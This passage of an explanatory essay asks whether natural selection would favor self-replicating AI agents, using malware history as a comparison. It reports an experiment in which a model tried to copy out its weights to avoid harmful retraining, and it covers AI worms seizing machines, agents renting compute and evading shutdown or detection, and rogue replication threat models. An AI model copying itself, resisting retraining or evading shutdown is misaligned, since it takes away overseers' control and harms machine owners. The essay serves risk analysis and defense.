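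Mirai's operators released new versions every few days or weeks, whereas an agent could in principle change in every generation. If the changes help, strains should displace their rivals faster. But a change made after a failure isn't always an improvement, and about 20 copies over one week are too few to show whether the better rewrites spread. Agents could also copy a useful change from rivals. The trait would then spread quickly while each strain's share stayed about the same, as happened with passwords in 2018.

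In the best-documented case outside the laboratory, people still directed the work. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which the coding agent Claude Code carried out 80–90% of the operations. People made decisions at four to six points in each campaign. The agent made the attackers faster but, unlike a worm, did not copy itself.

### Renting machines instead of taking them

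Malware normally spreads by breaking into machines, even when it earns money for its operator, whereas an agent with money could rent them. RepliBench suggests this is among the more feasible parts of self-replication, because models scored best on getting money and computing power. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that already try to earn money through gig work, prediction markets and new cryptocurrency tokens, but notes that many of these attempts fail and that the successes are hard to separate from hype.

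Renting processors would be expensive by the standards of malware. Qwen3.6-27B needs one processor, which Air and colleagues price at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. Sality's estimated earnings averaged about $51 a day, enough to rent one or two such processors. Agents that pay for a model by the call could start more cheaply, and some hosting is free.

Renting should slow displacement, at least while cloud companies have machines to spare, because an agent can grow without taking machines from a rival. Agents would compete on income and costs instead. Suppose agent A earns $50 a day, spends $40 and needs $100 to start a copy. It can start one every ten days, a growth rate of 0.1 a day. Agent B earns the same but spends only $35, so it grows at 0.15 a day. If there were one B for every ten As at the start, there would be ten Bs for every A after 92 days.

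A worm on stolen machines doesn't pay for them, which Guan and colleagues consider a dangerous advantage over defenders. But owners and rivals try to remove it, while an agent that rents its machines may go unnoticed for months. An agent would therefore tend to grow faster on stolen machines but survive longer on rented ones. An agent able to use both could replace lost machines faster than a rival limited to one source.

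### Sharing machines and bargaining

In Guan and colleagues' tests, copies of the worm cooperated. Each reserved a target before attacking, so that no two copies worked on the same machine. They shared the passwords they found, skipped machines that other copies held, and could retake a machine after its owner had cleaned it. Mirai's operators may have used their lists of lost devices to retake them, but the worm's copies do this themselves, so taking down one machine would not stop it.

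Cooperation within a strain should help it displace less organized rivals. Cooperation between strains would make displacement less likely, because strains that agree not to evict each other can both keep their machines. All the copies in these tests came from one program and followed rules the researchers had built in, so the results provide little evidence about whether rival agents would reach such an agreement.

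Agents could make offers to each other, which Mirai bots could not. Two agents could also share a machine by sending their requests to the same copy of an open-weight model, which would be easier than running a separate large model for each. Each agent would get slower answers, but the weights would take up memory only once.

A deal to share machines would be hard to keep, because an agent that lets a rival onto its machine risks losing the machine. Videostrong could make its customers share because it controlled access to the TV boxes. Without someone who controls access, agents would need a way to detect and punish cheating. Copies with the same goals would have less reason to cheat.

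### How exactly goals are copied

A copied file of weights is identical to the original, and in the trial across three continents each copy of Qwen3.6-27B also passed on its original instructions. But models with identical weights can behave differently. In Air and colleagues' other tests, a larger Qwen model refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third. The instructions and targets varied, so these results show how much behavior depends on circumstances, not that copying changed the model.

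Opus 4.6, the most successful model, succeeded in 81% of runs, but it could not copy itself because its weights are on Anthropic's servers. It installed the larger Qwen model instead, which succeeded in 19% of its own runs, so the next generation would not have inherited Opus's skill. The 33% achieved by Qwen3.6-27B is more important for selection because that model did copy itself.

Agents defined by text files would copy themselves less exactly than malware does, since they can edit the files and add records of what they have done. If the copies drift at random, an advantage fades over generations, and agents that have it displace others more slowly. But some changes could make an agent more inclined to spread. Suppose one agent in a thousand copies itself and its copies do the same, at a net rate of 0.1 copies per agent per day, while the others just keep running. After 69 days, half of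 all the agents would be its descendants.

Current agents may be able to replicate without having goals that lead them to do so. The UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents about being retrained for harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes another test, in which the agent has to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down, which gives the agent a reason to make copies even if nobody has told it to spread.

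### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can also use AI agents to find and repair weaknesses, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm for this purpose. Welchia did something similar without permission and disrupted networks, but a company could authorize an agent on its own machines and stop it if it caused problems. Defenders may also have better models, because a worm that runs its own model would presumably need open weights, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

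Patching and removal would affect displacement differently. In the earlier model, strain A spreads at 4 a day, B at 8, and both lose machines at 1 a day. Once A has settled, it leaves a quarter of the vulnerable machines free, so a few copies of B grow at 8 × 0.25 − 1, or 1 a day. If defenders patch half of the vulnerable machines, both spread rates halve, but A then leaves half of the remaining machines free. B still grows at 4 × 0.5 − 1, or 1 a day, so patching protects machines but doesn't slow B's takeover of the rest.

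If defenders instead remove infections twice as fast, both loss rates rise to 2 a day. A again leaves half of the machines free, so B grows at 8 × 0.5 − 2, or 2 a day. Faster removal shrinks both populations but doubles the rate at which B gains on A. If removal were fast enough, neither strain would survive.

That calculation assumes that defenders detect both strains equally well. Copying 119 gigabytes to a server and running a model there leaves traces, though AI companies do the same legitimately. Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes a copy takes with the median of ten days companies take to detect an intruder. AI monitoring could shorten that delay, which would favor the strain that is harder to detect.

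Agents that use a rented model have a different weakness, because the model's provider could cut off every copy that depends on it. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that model providers, hosting companies and financial services plan for this before such agents spread widely. But it also predicts that agents will be able to change models, so a cutoff would shift the population toward agents that switched models or ran on open weights.

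### Whether selection would favor selfish agents

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that species that behave selfishly toward others usually have an advantage. AI agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for people may therefore last longer and spread further. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) develops the argument and defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable systems is selfish by this definition, whatever it intends.

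Malware offers some support for Hendrycks's argument. Strains competed and varied, they used machines without regard for the owners, and almost all came to include code for killing rivals. But aggression toward other programs is different from selfishness toward people, and there is only weak evidence that this aggression helped strains grow.

Malware is an even poorer test of selfishness toward people. Nearly every strain exploited its victims from the start because its author designed it to, so there were hardly any unselfish strains for selfish ones to displace. Some operators limited how much processor time their miners used to avoid being noticed, which if anything suggests that selection can favor programs that do less visible harm. Hendrycks's argument also covers AI systems that people choose to use, whereas Mirai infected devices without their owners' consent.

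In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, an organization that tests AI models, examined the danger of AI agents that acquire resources, multiply and evade shutdown. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents. It still made a separate test threshold for this threat a lower priority, and focused on general abilities such as adapting and working autonomously.

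The record supports METR on both points, with some reservations. Sality and Kimwolf were hard to shut down, and new ways into machines, which require adaptation, contributed more to growth than any fixed trait. However, a single update ended Mozi's spread. Sality's infected files could also sit unused without anyone paying for them, whereas an agent that stops paying for its server or its model stops running. An agent that needs large processors also has far fewer machines where it could run undetected.

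Others doubt that selection is the right explanation. Iliopoulos and his co-authors raised the objection that people engineer each new version of malware, and a skeptic could extend it to AI models. Companies decide how to train them, every copy of the weights is identical, and users can abandon a model that behaves badly. Selection by people can also favor docility, as it did in dogs. On this view, people spread most of malware's useful traits by editing and copying code, so the people who build and run agents are the ones to watch.

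This objection is strong for current commercial models but weaker for agents that rewrite their own code or text files and pass the changes on. Such agents could meet all three of Lewontin's conditions without a programmer. They would not necessarily become more selfish, because that depends on whether selfish changes help them get machines, money or access to a model. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, the best chance of stopping them is before they have spread far, while selection has few variants to act on.
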